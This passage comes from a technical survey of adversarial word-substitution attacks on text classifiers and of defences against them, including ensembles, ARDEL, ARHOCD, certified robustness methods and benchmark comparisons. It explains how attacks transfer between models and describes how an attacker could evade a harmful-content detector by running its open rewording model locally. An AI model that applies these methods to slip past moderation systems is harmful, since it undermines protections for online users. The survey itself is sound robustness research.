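An attacker who knows nothing about a target can also build their own ensemble and make texts that fool it. These texts fooled other models more often than texts made for any single model, and in some cases more often than texts made for a copy of the target. The benefit of adding models to the ensemble levelled off at about six.

### A misread table

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, cite much higher transfer rates as a reason to distrust existing ensembles. They write that texts made to fool a convolutional network also fooled an LSTM 84.9% of the time and BERT 90.2%. If this were right, voting among these three models would be nearly useless.

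The figures come from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, and are accuracies, according to the original table's caption. The LSTM labelled 84.9% of the altered film reviews correctly and BERT 90.2%, so only about 15% and 10% of the attacks transferred. The text around the table reports higher transfer on SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the figures are lower, between 49% and 68%. This confirms that a lower figure means more attacks transferred.

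Even 10% may overstate the attack's effect on BERT, which mislabelled 9.1% of unaltered film reviews. This comparison is rough, because the convolutional network had labelled the reviews in the transfer test correctly before the attack, so they were probably easier than average. The table supports combining different models, at least for long film reviews and an attacker who targets only one of the models. The case for combining them is much weaker on SNLI, where 32% to 51% of the attacks transferred.

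### Confident mistakes

Averaging allows one confidently wrong member to outweigh the others, which majority vote does not. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, observed this in an ensemble of three adversarially trained image classifiers. When they summed the raw scores and attacked the whole ensemble, its accuracy fell to 51.9%, below the 54.9% of the best member alone. Two members were still right about two thirds of the time on the same altered images, but the third was so confident in its wrong answers that it determined the sum.

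With majority vote, the same three models kept 57.4%. This figure also comes from attacks on the whole ensemble, but such attacks are harder to run against a vote, because its result changes only when a member's prediction changes, which leaves no gradient for the attack to follow. Devvrit and colleagues designed several substitutes, one of which repeatedly attacks whichever correct member is closest to changing its prediction. Part of the vote's advantage may still reflect weaker attacks. Devvrit and colleagues list three earlier ensemble defences that had looked robust until other researchers attacked them properly.

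Some theory supports averaging. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, compare a single network with an average of two on "ambiguous pairs", inputs that lie close together but have different true labels. They prove that, under several assumptions, two networks make fewer errors on average. One assumption is that a network often classifies one input of a pair correctly with a score above a certain level, and the other wrongly with a score below it. A high-scoring correct answer can then outweigh a low-scoring wrong one. Successful attacks often produce high-scoring wrong answers instead, as the image experiment shows. Deng and Mu also worked with simple networks and tested their method on images, so the theorem gives no figure that a designer of text classifiers could use.

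### Members with word vectors of different sizes

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, tried to make ensemble members fail differently by varying only the number of values in each word's vector. They trained ten LSTM classifiers with vector sizes from 100 to 1,100 and attacked each with a method based on TextFooler. They then gave the altered texts to all ten classifiers and to ensembles of three and five members with different vector sizes.

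On film reviews, the model under attack scored 22% to 33%, while the ensembles scored 64% to 86%. The ensembles also had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 95% to 97%, than the single models, at 91% to 95%. The ensembles' advantage over the model under attack was smaller on tweets, where that model scored 56% to 67% and the ensembles 68% to 74%.

The ensembles' advantage mostly disappears when they are compared, more fairly, with a single model of a different size from the one under attack. Every such model scored between 68% and 86% on the film reviews, so replacing the model protected about as well as adding more. The three-member ensemble did worst, at 64% to 68%, on the attacks made for sizes 100, 500 and 1,000, which were presumably the sizes of its members. It scored at least 78% on all the others. If those were its members, the voting arithmetic describes the result well. On the attack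 made for size 100, the three models scored 26%, 69% and 74% separately. If their errors were independent, at least two of them would be right 62% of the time, and the ensemble scored 65%. For sizes 500 and 1,000, the same calculation gives 71% and 64%, and the ensemble scored 68% and 64%. In all three cases, either of the two members not under attack would have done better alone.

It is also unclear whether vector size is what matters. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not retrain a model with the same vector size and a different random start, and the results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that many attacks would fail against such a copy too. Most importantly, the experiment only replayed attacks made against single models, and did not include any made against the ensemble itself.

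### ARDEL: weights that change with the text

An ensemble can also adjust each member's influence for each text. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness through Dynamic Ensemble Learning*, built such a system, called ARDEL, from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicts each member's weight. A detector checks for signs of tampering, and the system then shifts weight away from the members it rates most susceptible. ARDEL also uses adversarial training on TextFooler's outputs, and it classifies noisy and partly masked versions of each text, a technique related to randomized smoothing.

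The reported gains are large. The table gives the results listed under BERT for TextFooler and includes FreeLB++, a variant of FreeLB, for comparison.

| Defence | News, clean accuracy | News, under attack | Film reviews, clean accuracy | Film reviews, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 10.2% | 93.3% | 7.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.0% | 54.7% | 94.3% | 44.2% |
| Noise and masking only | 94.3% | 52.6% | 90.9% | 60.0% |
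| ARDEL | 96.8% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 84.8% |

TextFooler is a favourable test for a system trained on its outputs, but ARDEL also kept 83% to 84% under two other attacks, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. Waghela and colleagues measured the ensemble's own contribution on two sentence-pair tasks. On one, noise and masking raised accuracy under TextFooler from 21.5% to 35.2%, and adding the ensemble raised it to 61.4%. On the other, the figures were 25.3%, 31.1% and 60.8%. The ensemble contributed more than the noise and masking on both tasks. However, the test does not separate the effect of the changing weights from the effect of having several models, so a plain vote might have done as well.

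The strength of the attacks is uncertain. ARDEL combines several language models, but Waghela and colleagues list its results under one model at a time and do not say plainly whether the attack program queried the whole ensemble. TextFooler needed more queries against ARDEL than against plain BERT (835 versus 348 on news, and 3,486 versus 540 on film reviews), so it was evidently attacking some defended system. Part of the increase may come from the random noise and masking, which obscure the small differences in score that TextFooler relies on.

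### ARHOCD: many rewordings and many members

The most elaborate of these systems is ARHOCD, which Chai and colleagues presented in December 2025 for detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. It starts from the idea that an attacker has to find one particular wording that fools the detector, while most other wordings of the same message would not. The system therefore produces other wordings itself and classifies those too:

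1. LLaMA, an openly available language model, rewords the incoming post several times while keeping its meaning. Chai and colleagues chose an open model because many commercial ones refuse to process harmful text.
2. Five members (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) each give the post and every rewording a probability of being harmful.
3. The system takes a weighted average of all these probabilities and flags the post if the result exceeds a threshold.

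An invented example with three members and two rewordings shows the effect:

| | Post as received | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Member B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Member C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The post as received fools two of the three members, so an ordinary majority vote would let it through. The plain average of all nine values is 0.66, high enough to flag the post at a threshold of 0.5.

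#### How the system sets the weights

Each of the nine values gets its own weight. The starting assumption is that disagreement signals unreliability. If members disagree about a text, its column should count for less, and if a member's answers vary across wordings of the same message, so should its row. The system computes the variance of each column, σₙ², and of each row, σₘ², and gives each value a starting weight that is typically proportional to

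$$\exp\left(e^{-\alpha\sigma_n^2} + e^{-\beta\sigma_m^2}\right)$$

where α and β set how strongly disagreement counts. In the example, the variance is 0.069 for the post as received and at most 0.007 for the rewordings. With α and β both set to 10, the post's share of the total weight drops from 33% to 24%, and steady member B's share rises to 48%. The weighted average is 0.72 instead of 0.66. A small neural network then learns from labelled data how to improve on these starting weights.

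The justification for using variance depends on an assumption that adversarial examples violate. A text's expected squared error is the variance of the members' answers plus the squared distance between their average and the truth. Chai and colleagues assume that this distance is the same for every wording of a message, which leaves only the variance to compare. But the distance is unusually large for an adversarial example. If an altered post fools every member to the same degree, its variance is zero and its starting weight is high. The learned network may correct this, and the rewordings can still outweigh the altered post.

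#### Training members and weights in turn

Chai and colleagues split the training data in two and add adversarial versions of the texts to both halves. They train the members on one half while the weights stay fixed, then train the weighting network on the other half while the members stay fixed. They alternate between these steps until neither improves much. If both steps used the same texts, the members would look more reliable than they are, because they had been trained on those texts, and the network would learn to give too much weight to the wrong members. If the members are already in use, an operator can train only the weighting network, which takes less computation but gives worse results.

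#### What the lower bound assumes

Chai and colleagues also derive a minimum probability that the system is right. For M members and N rewordings, with equal weights, it is

$$P(\text{correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2}{(N+1)\,M^2\,\delta^2}$$

Here σₘ² is the variance of a member's answers across wordings, and δ is the distance between the expected average probability and the threshold. If each variance is 0.04 and δ is 0.2, one member with nine rewordings is right at least 90% of the time, and five members with nine rewordings each are right at least 98% of the time. More rewordings raise the bound. More members also raise it if they are about as steady as the existing ones and leave δ roughly unchanged. Adding an erratic member, or one that pulls the average towards the threshold, can lower it.

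The formula requires the predictions to be uncorrelated, but the main derivation does not state this. Here they are probably correlated, because one language model writes all the rewordings from the same post and the ensemble members are closely related models trained on the same data. If every pair of the 50 predictions had a correlation of 0.3, the bound would fall from 98% to 69%, and adding more rewordings could not raise it above 70%.

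The derivation also requires the expected average to lie on the correct side of the threshold. Chai and colleagues justify this by saying that each member does better than random guessing, but a member can be good overall and still misjudge a particular message in most wordings. In that case, by the same mathematics, adding rewordings makes the wrong answer more certain. Finally, the derivation treats the attacker's text as another random wording and assumes equal weights, whereas ARHOCD uses learned ones. It therefore supports averaging but does not guarantee a correct answer.

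#### What the tests found

Chai and colleagues used 998 comments for hate speech, 6,425 tweets for rumours and 10,319 forum posts for extremism, and tested on about a tenth of each. They report better robustness than competing methods on all three datasets. Their main results cover rumours, and the detailed figures for hate speech and extremism are in appendices. The hate-speech test used only 100 comments, so it can reliably detect only large differences.

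Before testing the full system, they tested the rewordings with equal weights. The table gives attack success rates on rumours. DeepWordBug edits characters, TFAdjusted is the version of TextFooler with tighter limits, TREPAT uses a language model to rephrase passages, and ExplainDrive uses explanations such as LIME's to choose its targets.

| Detector | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
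|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, undefended | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| BERT after a language model cleans the text | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| BERT averaged over rewordings | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| ARDEL | 21% | 19% | 20% | 27% |
| Five members, using the least uncertain | 17% | 16% | 24% | 22% |
| Five members averaged over rewordings | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

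Most of the protection comes from the language model. It cuts the highest attack success rate against BERT from 75% to 32%, and using five members instead of one lowers it further to 20%. A single clean-up by a language model does nearly as well as averaging over several rewordings. ARDEL also does reasonably well in this retest, but the much simpler rule of choosing the least uncertain of five members beats it on three of the four attacks.

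TFAdjusted fooled undefended BERT on 58% of the rumours, which looks oddly high beside the 5% to 15% that Morris and colleagues measured on other datasets after tightening TextFooler's limits. Rumours may be easier to perturb, or the limits may have been looser in this test.

Chai and colleagues then tested the complete ARHOCD against rival methods that they had upgraded with five members and, where needed, rewordings or other altered copies of the text. This made the comparison fairer and the gaps smaller. Against ExplainDrive, which no detector had seen in training, ARHOCD had an accuracy of 82.9% and the best rival 82.1%. The attack success rates were 13.2% and about 15%. Removing parts of ARHOCD gave these accuracies on attacked texts:

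| Version | Attacks seen in training | Unseen attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Fixed weights for the members | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Adversarial training of the members only | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| No adversarial training | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| RoBERTa as the only member | 78.9% | 69.2% |

Using several models adds almost 14 percentage points against the unseen attack, adversarial training adds nearly 4, and text-dependent weights add about 1. Training the weights adversarially as well as the models adds 1.4 points against familiar attacks and 0.4 against the unseen one, though the latter gain is not statistically significant. A simpler system with several models, a language model for rewording and fixed weights would keep most of the benefit.

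These tests probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The comparison with upgraded rivals used the same attacked texts for every detector, so the attacks were not tailored to ARHOCD. In the earlier test of equal weights, Chai and colleagues assume the attacker knows the detector but do not say clearly whether the attack programs queried the whole system, including the rewordings. Since LLaMA is openly available, an attacker could run a copy, reword each candidate post in the same way, and keep only the posts whose rewordings also evade the ensemble's members.

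## Mathematical guarantees against word replacement

Tests with attack programs can overestimate robustness, because a better search might succeed where those programs failed. Certification avoids this by proving that no allowed attack can succeed. The defender first lists the permitted substitutes for each word. A prediction f(x) = y is certified if a proof shows that f(x′) = y for every text x′ the list permits, including those with every word replaced. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the classifier is right and the proof succeeds. Accuracy against a perfect attacker lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy under any real attack.

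Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that a program can try every combination if the attacker may replace only a few words. But if any number of words may be replaced, the median film review used by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* has 10³¹ permitted versions, so a proof has to cover them all without listing them.

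### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lowest and highest possible value for every number inside the network. It first draws a box around the vectors of a word and its substitutes. In the earlier invented example, "superb" was at (0.8, 0.4), "splendid" at (0.4, 0.1) and "great" at (0.9, 0.0). The smallest box containing these three vectors extends from 0.4 to 0.9 in the first number, a, and from 0.0 to 0.4 in the second, b.

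The program then calculates the range of outputs the first layer can produce from inputs in the box. Suppose a linear unit computes 1.5a + 2.0b. Its lowest value in the box is 1.5 × 0.4 + 2.0 × 0.0 = 0.6, and its highest is 1.5 × 0.9 + 2.0 × 0.4 = 2.15. If this output is the positive score minus the negative score, it stays above zero throughout the box, so neither substitute can change the label.

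With a negative weight, the lowest output comes from the highest input, so for 1.5a − 2.0b the box gives a range from 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to 1.35 − 0 = 1.35. The three words give 0.4, 0.4 and 1.35, all positive. The −0.2 comes from the corner (0.4, 0.4), where there is no word. IBP would therefore fail to certify this prediction, even though no permitted replacement can change it. IBP never certifies a prediction that a permitted replacement can change.

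Later layers take the ranges from earlier ones as their inputs. For example, a unit that turns negative numbers into zero changes the range −0.2 to 1.35 into 0 to 1.35. After the last layer, the program compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible score of every other label, and certifies the prediction if the correct label's score is still higher.

The unneeded space in the boxes accumulates from layer to layer, so the bounds on an ordinary network are nearly useless. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network on the bound itself:

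$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \kappa\,L_{\text{upper}}(\theta, x, y)$$

L is the usual loss, L_upper is the highest loss that the final ranges allow, and κ sets the weight given to L_upper. In the example with two positive weights, the loss is 0.13 for "superb" and 0.37 for "splendid", the worst real substitute, while the bound is 0.44. Adversarial training uses the worst alteration its search finds, so it may underestimate the attacker. IBP training overestimates the attacker because it in effect allows vectors that belong to no word, and even different vectors for different units. IBP training also adjusts the word vectors so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. Without this adjustment, no network was certified robust on more than 52.2% of the development reviews.

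The table gives the results for a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under GeneticAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation (four random rewordings per review) | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The two figures for IBP are less than a point apart, so even a perfect attacker with the same word list could do little more damage than GeneticAttack. Training with IBP lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. The network reached only 86% on the training reviews, and making it larger did not help. Certifying 1,000 reviews took only five seconds, while running GeneticAttack on them took over three hours.

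### SAFER: a vote over random rewordings

IBP needs access to every layer, and its bounds get looser as networks get deeper. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead uses randomized smoothing, which needs only the classifier's predictions. It rewords the text at random many times, classifies every version with the same model, as DNE does, and takes the majority label.

There is some reason to expect such a vote to be stable. Yang and colleagues found that for about 90% of film reviews, BERT still answered correctly on more than nine in ten random rewordings, even though an attacker could fool it on almost 90% of reviews by changing 4.5 words on average. This doesn't guarantee that the vote will withstand an attacker, who searches for the rare rewordings that cause errors, so SAFER also has to limit how far an attacker can move the vote.

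For each word, the program has a set of options from which it draws a random replacement. Suppose "superb" and "splendid" each have 100 options, of which they share 95. If an attacker swaps one for the other, 95% of the random draws can be paired with identical draws for the original word, and only the other 5% can change any votes. With several words, the most that any label's vote share can move is

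$$q = 1 - \prod_i o_i$$

where oᵢ is the smallest overlap between the options of word i and those of any of its synonyms. The attacker may lower the correct label's share by q and raise a rival's by q, so the prediction is certified if

$$p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{rival}} > 2q$$

If two words can change, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90, q is 0.145 and the lead must exceed 29 percentage points, so a vote of 70% to 30% passes but 60% to 40% does not. If twenty words can change, each with an overlap of 0.95, q rises to 0.64 and no lead is large enough.

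Long texts are therefore certifiable only if most overlaps are complete. SAFER achieves this by drawing options from chains of synonyms. If a chain connects no more than K words, each of them gets the whole group as its options, and swapping one for another leaves the vote unchanged. Raising K makes more groups complete but also mixes in words with other meanings. Ye and colleagues measured the effect with a convolutional network on IMDB:

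| Options per word (K) | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

IBP certified 79.7% in the same comparison, so SAFER's advantage on a small network is slight. SAFER's main benefit is that it also works with BERT, where it certified 87.35% of reviews. Undefended BERT kept only 20.1% accuracy under TextFooler. On Amazon reviews, however, SAFER certified only 24.9% with the convolutional network, and IBP certified 14.0%. SAFER also estimates the vote from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the operator can set at, for example, 1%.

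### Text-CRS: insertion, deletion and reordering

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended the vote to other edits by splitting a text into a table of word vectors and a table of their positions. Each kind of edit gets its own random noise and its own radius, which is the largest change that the proof covers:

- For replacement, the program picks close synonyms more often than distant ones. A substitute uses up more of the radius the further down the synonym list it is. A radius of 200 covers replacing all 50 words of a text with their fourth-closest synonyms.
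- For reordering, the program shuffles words within groups of size λ, and the radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels. With groups of 100 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 80. Swapping two words ten places apart uses up 20.
- For insertion, the program shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise to the vectors. The radius for the vectors is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and the same vote, it is 1.28.
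- For deletion, the program shuffles the text and blanks out each word with a fixed probability. The radius is a number of words.

At the best noise level for each setting, Text-CRS had an average certified accuracy of 90.2%, just below the 91.2% clean accuracy of undefended models. The 90.2% figure has no stated radius and probably counts certificates of any size. In the same comparison, SAFER certifies 80% to 90% of Amazon reviews, almost certainly under a different guarantee from the one behind the 24.9% that Ye and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues' graphs show certified accuracy falling as the radius grows, then dropping abruptly to zero.

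A more basic problem with the insertion certificate is that its radius is a distance between vectors, which a single inserted word can exceed. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a competing method, states that such certificates typically fail to cover real insertions, deletions or replacements of any number.

The reordering results also depend on the task. BERT kept a certified accuracy of 92% to 94% even when the program shuffled whole texts, so word order evidently matters little for classifying these film reviews, product reviews and news items. Accuracy would probably fall much more on a task in which "not good, but cheap" and "good, but not cheap" had different labels.

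### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

AdaptDel's guarantee is stated as a number of edits, so it needs no synonym list. The method deletes words at random from copies of the text, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Suppose it deletes each word with probability 0.9 and an attacker replaces r words. All r replacements are deleted from a share 0.9ʳ of the copies, leaving those copies the same as they would be without the attack. Five replacements can therefore change each vote share by at most 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percentage points. A vote of 95% to 5% would at worst become 54% to 46%, leaving the result unchanged, but a sixth replacement could change it. A similar argument covers insertions and deletions.

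Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be classifiable, so AdaptDel deletes more from them. On Yelp reviews, IMDB, spam and unreliable news, this raised the average radius by more than 50% over earlier methods with a fixed deletion rate, and clean accuracy fell by no more than two points. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-word text with a vocabulary of 50,000, one more replacement multiplies the number of variants by up to ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to only about four or five more edits.

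For large language models, the radii are small. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, using only its answers. The average radius was 1.58 words on one-sentence film reviews and 3.51 on news, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK, which masks random words. CluCERT's figures are also doubtful, because it first has a language model cut the text to its most important words, and the radius applies only to the shortened text. The proof also assumes that a hidden word cannot influence the copies, but CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word.

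Another approach is to train networks so that any change in the input has less effect on the output. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) introduced GBM, which limits how steeply the output can change. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit how quickly that slope can change. They prove a bound on the output, but their "certified" accuracies are not guarantees, because they come from running three attack programs on texts that the model had already classified correctly. Because only those texts count, their convolutional network can score 92.3% under attack on IMDB with a clean accuracy of only 79.4%. Multiplying the two kinds of figure gives ordinary accuracy under attack. On that measure, S-GBT's convolutional network has 64% accuracy on IMDB under its most damaging attack, compared with 69% for GBM. Its LSTM has 76%, also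 compared with 69%. S-GBT is therefore a promising training method, at least for LSTMs.

### What the proofs do not cover

IBP and SAFER let the attacker change every word, but only to words on the list. If "marvellous" is missing from the entry for "superb", the proof does not apply to a review that uses it. As with ASCC and DNE, the defender has to know which synonyms the attacker will use.

AdaptDel and RanMASK allow any replacement word but only a few edits, so their certificates also cover edits that reverse the meaning. If a certificate covers one replacement in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", the classifier must still answer "positive" when "awful" replaces "superb". A large radius on such a short text would be a fault, which probably explains in part why the radii on one-sentence reviews are small. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a proxy for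 preserving meaning.

Both kinds of guarantee usually exclude free paraphrases. Turning the invented review into "There isn't much of a story, but the cast is wonderful" takes at least eight word edits, and no synonym list would permit the new sentence structure. The classifier may still label the paraphrase correctly, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. Attacks that go beyond the radius do succeed. TextBugger still had a 41% success rate on one-sentence film reviews when CluCERT was protecting Vicuna, an open language model.

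### Explaining a vote over altered copies

A smoothed classifier's decision depends on a vote over many altered copies of the text, so an attribution computed by running the underlying model once on the original text may explain a different decision. LIME and Shapley values can explain the vote, but they require a lot of computation. If they need 1,000 altered versions of the text and each version needs its own vote over 1,000 copies, one explanation takes a million runs of the model.

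*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) applies to classifiers that vote over randomly masked copies of a text, and it scores each word from the votes already collected. A word's score is the winning label's share of the votes on copies that contain the word, divided by the number of words in the text. If 95% of the votes are positive on copies with "superb" and 60% on copies with "thin", the two words score 0.106 and 0.067 in the nine-word review. The scores of all the words add up to the winning label's vote share. An irrelevant word gets roughly the average score rather than zero, so only the ranking is informative. Wang and Jia prove that this ranking matches the ranking by Shapley values computed for the vote.

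To test faithfulness, they deleted the 10% of words that each method ranked highest from unattacked IMDB reviews and checked whether the vote changed its label. The label changed for 60% of reviews with EnsembleSHAP, 30% with Shapley values computed on the underlying model, and 6% with LIME on that model. On one-sentence film reviews, EnsembleSHAP's lead over Shapley values was much smaller, 36.5% to 32%.

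This method does not carry over directly to SAFER, which replaces words instead of masking them. If "superb" has 100 equally likely options, it appears in only about one copy in a hundred, so the votes contain little information about that word. They can show how much the position matters, or how the vote differs between groups of substitutes. If "superb" and "splendid" have identical options, swapping one for the other in a review does not change the distribution of copies, so any explanation based only on those copies and their votes must give both words the same score, apart from sampling error.

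## Experiments with word-replacement attacks

Researchers test a defended classifier against word replacements that no certificate covers by running attack programs on it and counting its mistakes. The results vary widely, and some large apparent gains occur because the attack programs failed to search properly.

### Training on one attack and testing with others

Before 2021, most studies that trained classifiers on altered texts tested them only against the attack used in training, where improvement is expected. Yoo and Qi also tested their A2T-trained classifiers against other attacks. The table gives attack success rates against BERT on IMDB film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. A2T-MLM is the context-aware variant of A2T, and BAE is another context-aware attack.

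| Attack | IMDB, ordinary training | IMDB, A2T training | IMDB, A2T-MLM training | SNLI, ordinary training | SNLI, A2T training | SNLI, A2T-MLM training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 34.5% | 53.3% | 15.6% | 47.2% |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6% | 61.7% | 48.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 88.2% | 97.5% | 92.2% | 94.1% |
| BAE | 60.5% | 46.7% | 52.4% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 60.9% |

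A2T training works well against A2T's own attack but much less well against the context-aware variant, A2T-MLM, whose success rate on SNLI barely changed. Similarly, classifiers trained with A2T-MLM resisted that attack far better than before but gained only 6 to 8 percentage points against A2T.

A2T training does not reliably protect against TextFooler, even though both attacks take their substitutes from the same kind of word-vector table. TextFooler works under much looser limits and can replace any number of words. On IMDB, A2T training raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from about 14% to 32%. On one-sentence film reviews, it lowered TextFooler's success rate only from 91.6% to 90.6%. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, the success rate rose from 55.9% to 57.9% after A2T training and to 67.7% after A2T-MLM training.

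Yoo and Qi tested A2T-trained BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews that TextFooler had already altered to fool ordinary BERT, and the A2T-trained model labelled 94% of them correctly. When TextFooler attacked that model directly, it still succeeded 66% of the time. Testing only on the old examples would therefore have hidden most of the model's vulnerability.

Some of the protection on long reviews also has little to do with training on attacks. Yoo and Qi trained another BERT with SSMBA, a general augmentation method that corrupts texts at random and uses a language model to repair them. On IMDB, this reduced A2T-MLM's success rate to 59.6%, slightly lower than A2T training did. On one-sentence reviews, SSMBA helped less than A2T training and did not reduce the A2T attack's success rate.

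The context-aware results are harder to interpret because some of the substitutes reverse the meaning of a text. On all four datasets, RoBERTa, generally the better classifier, resisted the A2T attack better than BERT but resisted A2T-MLM less well. Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa often classifies such altered texts correctly by their new meaning, which the test then counts as a successful attack.

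The two kinds of training also affected clean accuracy differently. A2T training raised BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB from 93.97% to 94.49% and left it almost unchanged on SNLI (90.29% to 90.16%). A2T-MLM training lowered it to 93.05% on IMDB and 87.87% on SNLI. The film-review classifier also labelled Yelp reviews less accurately after A2T-MLM training (90.7%) than after ordinary training (92.1%) or A2T (92.5%).

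### Two benchmarks that disagree

Separate studies use different attacks and datasets, so benchmarks that test many defences under the same conditions should be more informative. In 2025, Wang and Lin compared eight defences and attacked every text in their test sets. The table gives their results for BERT on SST2, a set of one-sentence film reviews. The TextBugger attack mixes misspellings with word replacements. The training times are for RoBERTa, relative to ordinary training.

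| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% | 1 |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% | 4.2 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% | 1.1 |

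Label smoothing trains a classifier with target probabilities somewhat below 100%. TTSO changes how training turns raw scores into probabilities, and TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's variant of it. Neither method alters texts or word vectors.

On these figures, adversarial training on word vectors is not worth the extra training time. PGD took more than six times as long as ordinary training, and the model correctly classified about 39 more of the 1,821 reviews under attack by TextFooler. On another set of one-sentence reviews, it lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, from 9.9% to 5.4% under the same attack.

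Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, had concluded that adversarial training was still the most effective defence. Their tests also used BERT and TextFooler:

| Defence | News, clean accuracy | News, under attack | IMDB, clean accuracy | IMDB, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Training on altered texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
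| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 26.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| TAVAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 90.4% | 28.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

FreeLB++, their own variant of FreeLB, removes the limit on how far the search may move the word vectors and takes more steps, 30 for news and 10 for IMDB.

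The results disagree partly because Li and colleagues restricted the attacker. An attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in an IMDB review, and could try no more than 50 substitutes per word. They also capped the queries at 50 times the number of words, or about 10,400 for an average IMDB review. Wang and Lin used a software library's default settings, which don't limit the share of words TextFooler can change.

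Li and colleagues set these caps at a level where loosening them would hardly have helped the attacks against undefended BERT. Fooling a defended classifier may take more changes, so the same caps could stop an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Their figures therefore probably overstate somewhat how well the defences work.

The kind of text seems to matter at least as much. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa with PGD on several datasets. They used Wang and Lin's PGD settings and, for every dataset, TextFooler's default attack settings. PGD raised accuracy under attack only from 17.8% to 19.9% on one-sentence film reviews, and accuracy fell from 5.8% to 4.9% on tweets, but on news accuracy rose from 31.6% to 45.9%. FreeLB showed the same pattern. A news item probably contains more useful words for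 a classifier to learn to rely on than a short review does. Wang and Lin's benchmark has no long reviews or news items, and Li and colleagues' has no short reviews.

Robustness also depends on the perturbation limit and the number of steps used in training. In a separate test on news, Li and colleagues varied the limit on PGD's perturbations. Accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% with a limit of 0.01, 43.6% with a limit of 0.1 and 45.2% with a limit of 1, which had the same effect as no limit. FreeLB++ was most robust with about 30 steps, but its clean accuracy peaked at 5, the number Wang and Lin used. More steps might have improved Wang and Lin's results, but 30 steps take about six times as many passes through the model as 5.

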